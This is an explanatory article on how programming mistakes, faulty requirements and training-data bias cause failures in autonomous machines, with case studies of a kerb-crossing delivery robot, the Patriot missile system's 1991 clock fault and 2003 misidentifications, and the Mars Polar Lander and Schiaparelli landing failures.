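# Programming errors and training bias in the decisions of autonomous machines, and how they are found and corrected

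## How an autonomous machine decides, and where people put errors into it

An autonomous machine chooses its own actions from sensor readings, without a person approving each one. Robotaxis, delivery drones, planetary landers and some air defence systems work this way. The machine's software may contain rules written by a programmer, such as "if the leg sensor fires, stop the engine". It may also contain a model made by supervised learning, in which a training program fits the model to examples labelled with the answers it should give, such as street photographs with a box round every pedestrian. Many machines use both. People write the rules, choose the examples and supply the answers, and an honest mistake in any of these can affect what the machine does. If a mistake in the examples slants the model's decisions in one direction, the model has a training bias.

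A small delivery robot at a kerb is about the simplest example of how an autonomous machine decides, because it only has to choose whether to cross or wait. Starship, a company that runs such robots, maps the crossing points in an area before service begins, and its robots stay on the pavement if there is doubt about the traffic. According to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022), the robots' sensors detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. Radwan, Winterhalter and colleagues at the University of Freiburg give a much more detailed account of the decision in *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2017). They placed a robot named Obelix beside three streets, recorded the traffic and published the data.

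### From sensor reading to action

Engineers usually divide a driving decision into perception, prediction and planning. Perception works out what is around the machine. On Obelix, laser scanners and two car radars, one facing left and one right, supplied the raw measurements, and tracking software grouped the laser points into obstacles and estimated each one's position, size and speed. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses what the machine should do, and a control layer turns that choice into commands to the wheels.

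A Starship patent application follows this order closely. TLI Magazine's *Starship Technologies' Autonomous Delivery Cart* describes how radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) detects moving objects and how the software predicts each object's path from its past direction and speed. The software uses these paths to compute when and where a collision could happen. Because the measurements are noisy, it adjusts the estimate with records of how cars have driven down that road before.

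The early stages of this pipeline have long relied mainly on learned models, while the later ones have relied mainly on hand-written logic. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. Neural networks find obstacles in the sensor data, and a Kalman filter, a standard formula for merging noisy measurements, combines the results. Neural networks also commonly estimate the probability of each path an obstacle might take. The planner solves an optimisation problem under constraints that programmers set, such as keeping a given distance from obstacles and staying near the lane centre. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still describes path planning in such modular systems as mostly rule-based.

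The connections between the stages are a weak point. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a perception module tuned for detection scores that have little to do with what the planner needs. Partly for this reason, some companies now train one network for the whole task. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, date the change at Tesla to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of rule code with a single network that turns camera images into steering and pedal commands. Such a network still has to perceive, predict and plan in some sense, but engineers may not find a separate piece of software for each.

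### A rule and a classifier for the same kerb

Radwan and colleagues reduced the crossing decision to a yes-or-no question of whether it is safe to cross now, given the last five seconds of measurements. They cut their recordings into about 1,270 five-second intervals, and people labelled each one safe or unsafe. They then compared a hand-written rule with several classifiers, the best of which was a random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the measurements, such as whether the nearest object is closer than a certain number of metres, and the training program selects these tests.

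| | Hand-written rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | distance *r* and approach speed *v* of each object | distance, approach speed and angle of each object over five seconds |
| Calculation | *T* = *r* / *v* for each object | *s* = share of trees that vote "safe" |
| Decision | wait if any *T* is below 10 seconds, otherwise cross | cross if *s* is at least *c*, otherwise wait |
| Origin of the numbers | programmers chose the 10 seconds | the training program chose the tests in the trees; programmers choose *c* |

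The ten seconds are roughly the time Obelix needed to cross. A car 80 metres away that approaches at 10 metres per second would arrive in 8 seconds, so the robot waits. At 7 metres per second it would arrive in 11.4 seconds, so the robot goes. This rule predicts arrival times by assuming that every car keeps its present speed. The random forest contains no such assumption and was not built to forecast where the cars would go, but its last step is also a threshold test. With *c* at one half, the forest decides by simple majority, and a higher *c* makes the robot wait more often.

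To test how well the methods worked in a new place, Radwan and colleagues trained the classifiers at two crossings with traffic lights and tested all the methods at a zebra crossing. They measured precision, the share of "safe" verdicts that agreed with the human labels, and recall, the share of safe intervals that a method recognised. Low recall makes a robot wait unnecessarily, while low precision can send it into traffic. The forest reached a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 82.8%. The rule's precision was 65.6%, so about one in three of its "safe" verdicts fell in an interval that people had labelled unsafe.

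The gap is large, but the comparison slightly favored the forest, whose settings were tuned by exhaustive search while the rule used one fixed number. The scores measure agreement with the annotators, which is a stand-in for safety. Even at 98.6%, about one "safe" verdict in seventy is wrong.

In *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing*, Radwan, Burgard and Valada (2018) doubted that better rules could close the gap. The right way to cross depends on whether pedestrians have priority, as they do at a zebra crossing but not at an unmarked side street, and on street width, middle islands and the direction of traffic. Someone would have to write rules for all these conditions and then revise them for each region or city.

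### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three things that everyday language calls "errors": failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. For an autonomous machine, this is a wrong action that others can observe, such as a crash. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as a programmer's mistake in the code, and it stays dormant until some input activates it.

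An invented example with the kerb robot shows how a fault leads to an error and then to a failure. A programmer believes that the radar reports speed in kilometres per hour, so the code divides every reading by 3.6 to get metres per second. The radar already reports metres per second, so the division is a fault, but it has no effect while the street is empty. When a car appears 80 metres away at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), the software stores its speed as 3.9. This wrong value is the error. Perception passes it to planning, which divides 80 by 3.9, gets about 21 seconds, and returns "cross" because the result is above ten. The car is actually less than six seconds away. The robot rolls into the road, which is the failure and the first sign of the problem that anyone can see.

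The planning code contained no error. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, one component's failure becomes an external fault for the next, so a machine can visibly fail in a different component from the one where a person made the mistake. Many errors never become failures. Had the car been travelling at 4 metres per second, its true arrival time would have been 20 seconds and the computed time 72 seconds. Both are above ten seconds, so the robot would have crossed safely despite the wrong number in its memory. A team that tested only on quiet residential streets could easily miss this fault.

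Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what a system is meant to do, which is broader than its specification. A robot can therefore meet every written requirement and still fail, in which case the fault is in the specification. They add that people may recognise such a failure only after it happens, and may even then disagree about whether it was one.

### Where the mistakes enter

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish malicious faults from non-malicious ones. They divide the non-malicious faults into mistakes, which people make unknowingly, and bad decisions, which people make deliberately without realising the consequences. People can introduce either kind of non-malicious fault at any of the following points.

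The first place an error can enter is the requirement. Suppose a robot must cross a street only if no vehicle will arrive within ten seconds. Radwan and colleagues describe decisions based on vehicles up to 100 metres away, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about seven seconds. A robot with sensors of that range could not meet the requirement on a street with traffic at that speed, however well it was programmed.

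A coding mistake can be very small. Garcia and colleagues list missing condition checks and incorrect condition logic among the root causes. A programmer who writes "wait if all objects are less than ten seconds away" instead of "any" has built a robot that won't wait for a nearby car whenever a second one is far off. A wrong configuration value can do similar damage with no change to the code. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) uses the term "calibration data" for values that developers supply as parameters after building the software, such as country codes and left-hand or right-hand steering. The ten seconds and the cut-off *c* could both be calibration data.

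People can also introduce errors into the learned parts of a machine, for example through their choice of training examples. Robotics & Automation News (2018), in an article on delivery robots, pointed out that images sampled at even intervals contain plenty of pedestrians and cars but too few bicycles and animals for a model to detect those reliably. The sampling method unintentionally reproduced the scarcity of bicycles on the street.

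Labels are another source of error, and the Freiburg team reported that they were hard to produce. Its annotators had to judge each interval without knowing what came before or after. People differ in how long they watch the traffic and how bold they are, they change their minds on the spot, and the same person crosses wide and narrow streets differently.

Some systems copy demonstrations instead of using labels of this kind. The training program fits the model to what human drivers did in the same situation. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that this tends to reproduce human-style biases along with skill. This method also works poorly in rare situations, where recordings are sparse and the drivers were inconsistent.

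Updates can introduce errors at any of these points. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during use as development, with the same opportunities for new faults. An update can also break something that used to work, which is called a regression. Learned driving systems are updated routinely. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a cycle in which developers collect difficult cases from the fleet, retrain the model and deploy the new version.

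### Malfunction, and working as built

A robot that divides by 3.6 for no reason is malfunctioning, because its designers did not intend it to do that. Radwan and colleagues report a different kind of mistake, in which the sensors worked within their range and the program ran as written. A car hidden by the curve of the road came out of a side street and entered sensor range in the last second of the interval. The forest classified the interval as safe, so the robot would have gone ahead. The researchers believe that the car's brief, late appearance closely resembled a ghost detection, which is a track that corresponds to no real object.

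The car industry has a separate International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for each situation. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers what the industry calls SOTIF. Its introduction says it is needed because the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", yet a system without the faults that series covers can still behave dangerously. It may perceive its surroundings wrongly, handle unusual sensor input badly, or decide in a way people do not expect. ISO names machine learning as an area where this matters particularly. The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition, such as the car behind the bend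 in the kerb example.

The boundary between malfunctions and functional insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, and they are faults in the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, but the two take different work to find. A test against the requirements can expose a malfunction, because the requirements specify what should have happened. Such a test is much less useful when the requirement is wrong or nobody anticipated the situation.

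As of December 2026, the published editions of ISO 26262 (2018) and ISO 21448 (2022) are both under revision. A twelve-week vote on a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* opened on 14 October 2026. The draft still excludes the "nominal performance" of the systems, so the division between the two standards will probably stay. The next edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) applies the same division to AI components, adapting ISO 26262 for their malfunctions and extending ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026. All three standards apply to series-production road vehicles, so they don't cover the pavement robot, which only illustrates the distinction.

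### Why a learned fault has no faulty line

Someone who suspects the unit conversion can open the file, find the division and delete it. A single test with one approaching car confirms the repair, and the rest of the program stays the same.

In another of the forest's mistakes, a car slowed down throughout the interval, as drivers do at a zebra crossing when they mean to let someone cross. The annotators labelled the interval safe, but the forest returned "unsafe". Radwan and colleagues attribute this to too few similar examples in the training data. An engineer could print out every tree and trace the interval through each one to see which tests produced the verdict, but none of those tests is a human error. The training program chose them because they separated safe from unsafe intervals well in the data it had. The defect is the lack of similar examples in the training dataset, which is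 no longer part of the robot.

The explanation is also harder to confirm, so "hypothesized cause" is an apt term for it. To check it, the team would have to record more braking cars, label them, fit the forest again and run the same interval through the new version. They would also have to repeat the whole evaluation, because refitting can change any test in any tree, including tests that handled other situations correctly.

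In another case, it is unclear whether there was a fault. A car slowed in the first half of the interval and then sped up. The annotator labeled the scene "safe", but the forest classified it as "unsafe". People vary greatly in how they would label this scene, according to the paper, so a different annotator might have labeled it "unsafe" too.

### Ways of finding faults

Engineers have several methods for finding such faults or limiting their effects, and each suits some points of entry better than others.

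- In review and static analysis, people read the code, or a program examines it without running it, in search of defects such as a missing check.
- A proof establishes mathematically that the decision logic has a stated property in every situation a model covers, as researchers attempted for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.
- Simulation runs the software in a virtual street, and in a closed-loop test the robot's own movements change what it senses next.
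- A data audit goes back over the training examples and labels to look for wrong answers, missing objects and thinly covered categories.
- Subgroup testing computes error rates separately for, say, adults and children, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.
- Runtime monitoring adds a separate check that can override a decision during operation, an approach researchers tried on TaxiNet, a network that steers aircraft on the ground.
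- Field monitoring collects incidents after release, when the machine meets situations its developers did not stage.

A competent reviewer with the radar's manual would probably catch the division by 3.6, but could not find the problem with the car behind the bend by reading the random forest's source code. A simulation could reveal that problem if someone thought to put a side street at the bend.

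## The Patriot air defence system: a clock error in 1991 and misclassified aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system made up of radars, control computers and missile launchers. In automatic mode it fires at a target unless an operator stops it. Programmers wrote its decision rules by hand. In 1991 a rounding error, similar to the kerb robot's needless division by 3.6, kept a battery from firing at a missile that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in the first case the software worked as intended.

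### How the Patriot predicts where a target will be

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never engaged it. The General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress, later reviewed the software, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) is the main public account of the fault.

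A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the software calculates a small region of the sky, the range gate, in which a Scud should appear next. It then processes only the radar returns from inside that region. An object in the gate counts as a confirmed Scud, while an object outside it drops out of the calculation. The gate's position depends on how far the target should have moved since the last detection:

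*distance moved* = *v* × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Here *v* is the target's speed, *t*₁ the time of the last detection and *t*₂ the time of the next one. The computer counted time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, and the fault arose when it multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds.

### One tenth in 24 bits

A binary fraction is a sum of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. No finite sum of these equals one tenth, just as no finite decimal equals one third. In binary, one tenth is

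0.00011001100110011001100 1100…

and the pattern repeats for ever. The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had registers only 24 bits long. The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out what this did to the number. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the machine kept the first 23 digits after the point, those before the gap above, and cut off the rest. The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046. Each tick of the clock therefore came out too short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, which is about 0.000000095367 seconds.

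Eight hours contain 8 × 3,600 × 10 = 288,000 ticks, and 288,000 × 0.000000095367 gives an error of 0.0275 seconds. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, which gives an error of 0.3433 seconds. GAO lists the same two errors and how far each one shifts the range gate. The last column below multiplies these errors by the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour or 1,676 metres per second.

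| Running time | Ticks | Clock error | Shift listed by GAO | Shift at 1,676 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 46 m |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 115 m |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 575 m |

The two distance columns differ by about a fifth. GAO does not explain why, but dividing its distances by its clock errors gives roughly 2,000 metres per second in every row. Whoever prepared the table probably used that round figure for the Scud's speed, while the text gives the speed as approximately "Mach 5".

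The discrepancy does not change the outcome. Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, and data from Israel showed a 20% shift after eight hours. If these percentages refer to the gate's width, the 55-metre shift at eight hours means the gate was about 275 metres wide. A target at the centre would then fall outside the gate after a shift of about 137 metres, which the table lists for 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so at either speed its radar was searching several hundred metres from where the gate should have been.

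### The correction that stopped the errors from cancelling

Skeel noticed a flaw in this explanation. The formula uses the difference between two times, so if the clock is 0.3433 seconds slow at both detections, the error cancels out. For two radar pulses one second apart, the remaining error is a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

Skeel learned from further inquiries that programmers had tried to improve the clock. The original assembly code was about twenty years old, and the Army had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the call in all of them. The software could therefore subtract a time converted by the old method from one converted by the new method.

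Suppose two pulses arrive 360,000 and 360,001 seconds after start-up. The old conversion gives 359,999.6567 seconds for the first, and the new one gives the correct 360,001 for the second. The software therefore calculates a difference of 1.3433 seconds instead of 1, and places the gate more than half a kilometre too far along the missile's path.

Skeel does not name his informants, and GAO did not mention a partial correction. But his version does explain why the gate drifted further with every hour of running. If both times had carried the same error, it should hardly have drifted. By his account, the Dhahran failure was also a regression in the strict sense, because the truncated value of one tenth had done very little harm for years until someone corrected it in some places and missed others.

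### From the Israeli warning to the patch

The Army designed the Patriot for Europe, where it was expected to move often and run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in fixed positions, and US commanders declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders could shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate, the area where the radar looks for its target next, had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running.

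The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But its officials thought the Israeli experience was not typical, and they did not use the data to calculate when the system would stop working. At the observed rate of 20% in 8 hours, the gate's shift would reach 50%, the point of failure, in 20 hours. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack.

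Accounts differ on why the upgrade was delayed. Army officials told GAO that it took time to arrange air and ground transport in a war. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on the assumption that no one would leave the computer on for so long. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that specialists gave the upgrade low priority because of this assumption, and he blames a lack of contact between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers. Both explanations may be right, since the Army could have sent a warning to restart the computer every few hours without waiting for transport.

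GAO checked the corrected calculation for longer running times, and the Army later ran an endurance test, so this repair appears to have worked. However, it might not have saved the barracks. Skeel noted serious doubts about whether the Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

### The Tornado and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, so it directly threatens a Patriot battery. By 2003 the Patriot's software could classify an incoming object as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed crews to fire at it in self-defence. On the night of 22 March, early in the Iraq War, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

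The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry. The Patriot software judged a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an identification signal. The criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The summary does not give the thresholds. The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria as it began descending towards the base, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

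A rule designed to recognise many real types of missile can also match aeroplanes. Suppose, using invented figures, that one type of missile dives at 900 metres per second and another approaches on a shallow path at 250. A rule that covers both must accept shallow descents at 250 metres per second, and a jet descending to an airfield can fit that description. If the enemy has only the fast type, a minimum speed of 800 metres per second covers every missile it can fire and excludes the jet. The Board likewise said that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

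A reply to the encrypted identification signal would still have prevented the classification, but the Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The software therefore received no reply, as it would have from an enemy missile. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

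The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. The Board listed the criteria among eight contributory factors, which it did not rank. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). These findings are compatible, because tighter criteria would have made the transponder's failure much less dangerous, while the fault in the criteria would have stayed hidden, perhaps for the whole war, if the transponder had worked.

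### The F/A-18 and the false track

The second loss, in early April, was a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot died. This loss did not involve the anti-radiation criteria. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of both incidents for the Army. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a tactical ballistic missile. In *Patriot Wars*, however, Hawley (2017) wrote that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed this track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

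After the Tornado incident, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check each target again before firing. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no ballistic missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18. "Misclassified" describes this case only loosely, because the software classified a false track that the aircraft happened to be near.

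### What the US review found, and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. It also criticised the Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles during a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The review's public summary does not discuss how wide the classification criteria were, and the full report is classified.

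With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. At two million observations, a rule that misclassifies one friendly track in a million as a missile would still produce two false missiles, compared with nine real ones. Criteria that seem strict enough when there are many enemy missiles can therefore be dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

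Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown the Army that the software misclassified targets, but that upgrades did not fully fix the problem and operators did not learn of it in training. After the war, the Army issued new software, added oversight to firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Air Force took over approving Patriot shots. These changes fixed the problem much less completely than the earlier repair had fixed the clock. In the 2006 test of the new software, simulated shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", and in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

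### Bounding an error over every possible run

An afternoon's test of the 1991 software would have found almost nothing wrong with the clock. Abstract interpretation, which the French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, can check a program's behaviour over long runs without running it for that long. An abstract interpreter replaces each variable with a range that is certain to contain every value the variable can take, then works through the program with these ranges.

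For runs of up to 100 hours, the tick count lies between 0 and 3,600,000. The error of the old conversion, computed time minus true time, therefore lies in the interval [−0.3433, 0]. The error of the accurate conversion is practically [0, 0]. To subtract one interval from another, the tool takes the worst combination at each end:

[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*]

For an accurate time minus an old one, this gives [0, 0] − [−0.3433, 0] = [0, 0.3433]. If engineers had specified that the elapsed time may be wrong by at most 0.0687 seconds, the error at which the radar loses a Scud, the tool would have raised an alarm. It would have covered every run within the limit, including those that nobody thought to test.

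This method can also raise false alarms. If both times come from the old conversion, the same formula gives [−0.3433, 0.3433], although the real errors almost cancel, because plain intervals do not record that both errors come from the same truncated constant. More elaborate versions keep a symbol for each source of error. If *d* is the error per tick, a pulse at tick *n* has error −*nd*, a pulse ten ticks later has error −(*n* + 10)*d*, and the difference is −10*d*, about a millionth of a second. A tool that tracks errors this way would accept the original code and reject the half-corrected version.

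Airbus has used abstract interpretation on flight software. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser built by the Cousots and colleagues in Paris, proved that the A340's primary flight-control program contained no run-time errors of the kinds it checks, such as division by zero or a number too large for its storage. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took less than two hours. Airbus also used Fluctuat, an analyser from the French research agency CEA, to determine how far a computed result can drift from the exact one and to trace rounding errors to their sources.

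The Patriot's programmers had no such tools, and even these depend on the information engineers enter. If a clock counts upwards without limit, the analysis needs a maximum running time. An engineer who trusted the original requirement might have entered four hours. The calculated clock error would then have stayed below 0.014 seconds, and the tool would have raised no alarm.

The Tornado's case is harder because there was no wrong number to bound. An abstract interpreter could have proved that the software reported an anti-radiation missile exactly when a track met the criteria, and the proof would have been correct on the night of the accident. To expose the fault, someone would have had to add a requirement that the software never classify a coalition aircraft descending to Ali Al Salem as a missile, even if its transponder is dead. They would also have had to supply the ranges of speed,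 height and descent angle for such flights. An engineer could then check on paper whether those ranges overlap the criteria.

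## Landers and delivery drones that decided too early that they had reached the ground

A machine that lands by itself has to detect when it has reached the ground. It may tip over if it stops its engines too late, and it falls if it stops them too early. Between 1999 and 2024, two Mars landers, a Moon lander and a pair of Amazon delivery drones decided that they had landed while they were still about 40 metres to 5 kilometres up. The three landers, like the Patriot, used hand-written rules to make the decision. Amazon has not described its drones' logic in detail.

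### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal kept in memory

NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. It turned for entry, which pointed its antenna away from Earth as planned, and NASA never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set up a review board to investigate. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* presents the board's findings and describes the touchdown logic variable by variable.

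Each of the three legs carried a Hall-effect sensor, a magnetic device that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within about 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander could overturn, so a signal from one leg was enough to stop them. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt could trip a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. The plan was for the software to ignore the sensors until the radar measured a height of 40 metres. In simplified form, the program did this:

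```
every 10 milliseconds, for each leg:
    previous[leg] = current[leg]
    current[leg] = read_sensor(leg)
    if previous[leg] and current[leg]:
        touched[leg] = TRUE
    if touched[leg] and healthy[leg] and enabled:
        stop_engines()

once, when the radar measures 40 metres:
    for each leg:
        if previous[leg] and current[leg]:
            healthy[leg] = FALSE
    enabled = TRUE
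```

The program could set `touched` to TRUE, but no line in the loop set it back to FALSE. Engineers call such a value latched because it stays set after its cause has gone. According to JPL's timeline, the legs finished unfolding 4 minutes 13 seconds after entry, and the lander should have reached 40 metres at 5 minutes 16 seconds. The false touchdown would have stayed in memory for those 63 seconds.

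The check at 40 metres was meant to detect a sensor that was stuck on. But it used only the latest two readings, which by then correctly showed no contact, so the sensor passed. `enabled` then became true, and the program stopped the engines because it had recorded a touchdown more than a kilometre higher up.

The correction, which engineers made for the lander planned for 2001, is one extra line:

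```
    current[leg] = read_sensor(leg)
    touched[leg] = FALSE        # added
    if previous[leg] and current[leg]:
        touched[leg] = TRUE
```

Now `touched` describes only the latest two readings. A pulse at 1,500 metres has no effect at 40.

At 40 metres the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Mars's gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so without thrust it would have hit the ground at

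√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second.

The planned touchdown speed was 2.4.

### Why two readings were not enough, and five were too many

Whether a pulse caused trouble depended on its length. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. Between these limits, a pulse of *d* milliseconds covers two readings with probability (*d* − 10)/10, depending on when the readings fall. The probability is 20% for a 12-millisecond pulse and 60% for a 16-millisecond pulse.

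JPL tested the legs many times and found average pulse lengths of 5 to 33 milliseconds. Because those legs had been used heavily, engineers also unfolded the 2001 lander's legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The pulses lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. Each test produced a pulse longer than 20 milliseconds, and a signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines.

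Fixing the error by requiring more readings could have left no time to shut down the engines. A 33-millisecond pulse can cover four readings, so the rule would have had to require five. After a real touchdown, the first positive reading can come up to 10 milliseconds late, and the fifth comes 40 milliseconds after that. Together, these delays can use up the whole 50 milliseconds allowed. Clearing the old value takes no time, so it is a much better correction, although a long enough pulse below 40 metres would still stop the engines.

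All this establishes a fault in the code but only a probable cause of the crash, because the lander sent no telemetry (measurements transmitted to Earth) during the descent. Casani (2000), who chaired the review board, reported in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that it had found "compelling evidence" of premature shutdown but could not rule out six other plausible causes, such as a micrometeoroid damaging the heat shield or the parachute coming down on the lander. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* gives a separate panel's conclusion that nobody can know whether the lander reached the powered part of its descent, but that if it did, premature shutdown was almost certain.

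### A requirement lost between two teams

The project had a written requirement that could have prevented this. Under the system-level requirements, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. The same paragraph prohibited the software from using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later raised to 40.

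When engineers copied the paragraph into the software requirements, they kept the instruction to read the sensors early but dropped the limit on when the data could be used. JPL suggests that the programmers may therefore have seen no need to clear the stored value at 40 metres. Even the full paragraph might not have saved the lander, because it did not mention pulses from the legs. A programmer could also have taken "use" to mean "stop the engines", which the software was already prevented from doing until 40 metres.

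Engineers elsewhere in the project knew about the pulses from a test of the leg mechanism on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code line by line without the engineer responsible for the sensors. JPL suspects that the mechanical engineers did not pass on their results in time, and that nobody had told them how the software detected a touchdown. Without that information, they would have had little reason to report a pulse lasting a few hundredths of a second.

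The best chance to catch the fault came on 4 June 1998, when the team unfolded the legs of the complete spacecraft with the touchdown code running. No signal reached the software, because technicians had followed an incorrect drawing and miswired the sensors. They discovered the wiring error when they pushed up on the footpads and the software registered nothing. They corrected the wiring, pushed again and got the right response, but they did not repeat the leg-unfolding test.

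In another test, the team held one sensor permanently on. The software rejected that sensor, waited for the others and stopped the engines at the right moment. This gave the engineers some misplaced confidence in the logic, because the check at 40 metres could recognise a false signal only if the sensor stayed on.

An engineer finally exposed the fault by accident during a test on the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed the button for a simulated touchdown too early, noticed the mistake and let go, but the engines still shut down early.

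### Schiaparelli: a height below zero

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission, but it crashed on 19 October 2016. Unlike Mars Polar Lander, it transmitted measurements on the way down, so the cause is far better established. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports that the inquiry board traced the crash to a wrong estimate of which way up the capsule was.

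The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the capsule began to swing beneath it. Its rotation was measured by an inertial measurement unit, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers. The capsule briefly turned faster than the unit could measure, and the unit set a flag indicating that its reading had reached the maximum, a condition called saturation. While the flag was set, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were turning at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees.

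Simulations before the flight had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, which engineers still considered safely below the maximum. By a rough calculation, an error of 165 degrees takes about one second to build up at slightly over 150 degrees per second, but the error would be less than 3 degrees after the 15 milliseconds that the project believed the flag lasted.

The swinging soon died down, but the estimated angle remained wrong because the software found orientation by adding up rotation, which carries every old error forward. As with the stored touchdown on Mars Polar Lander, a brief disturbance high above the ground still affected decisions after it had ended, although this error was not a latch in the programmer's sense.

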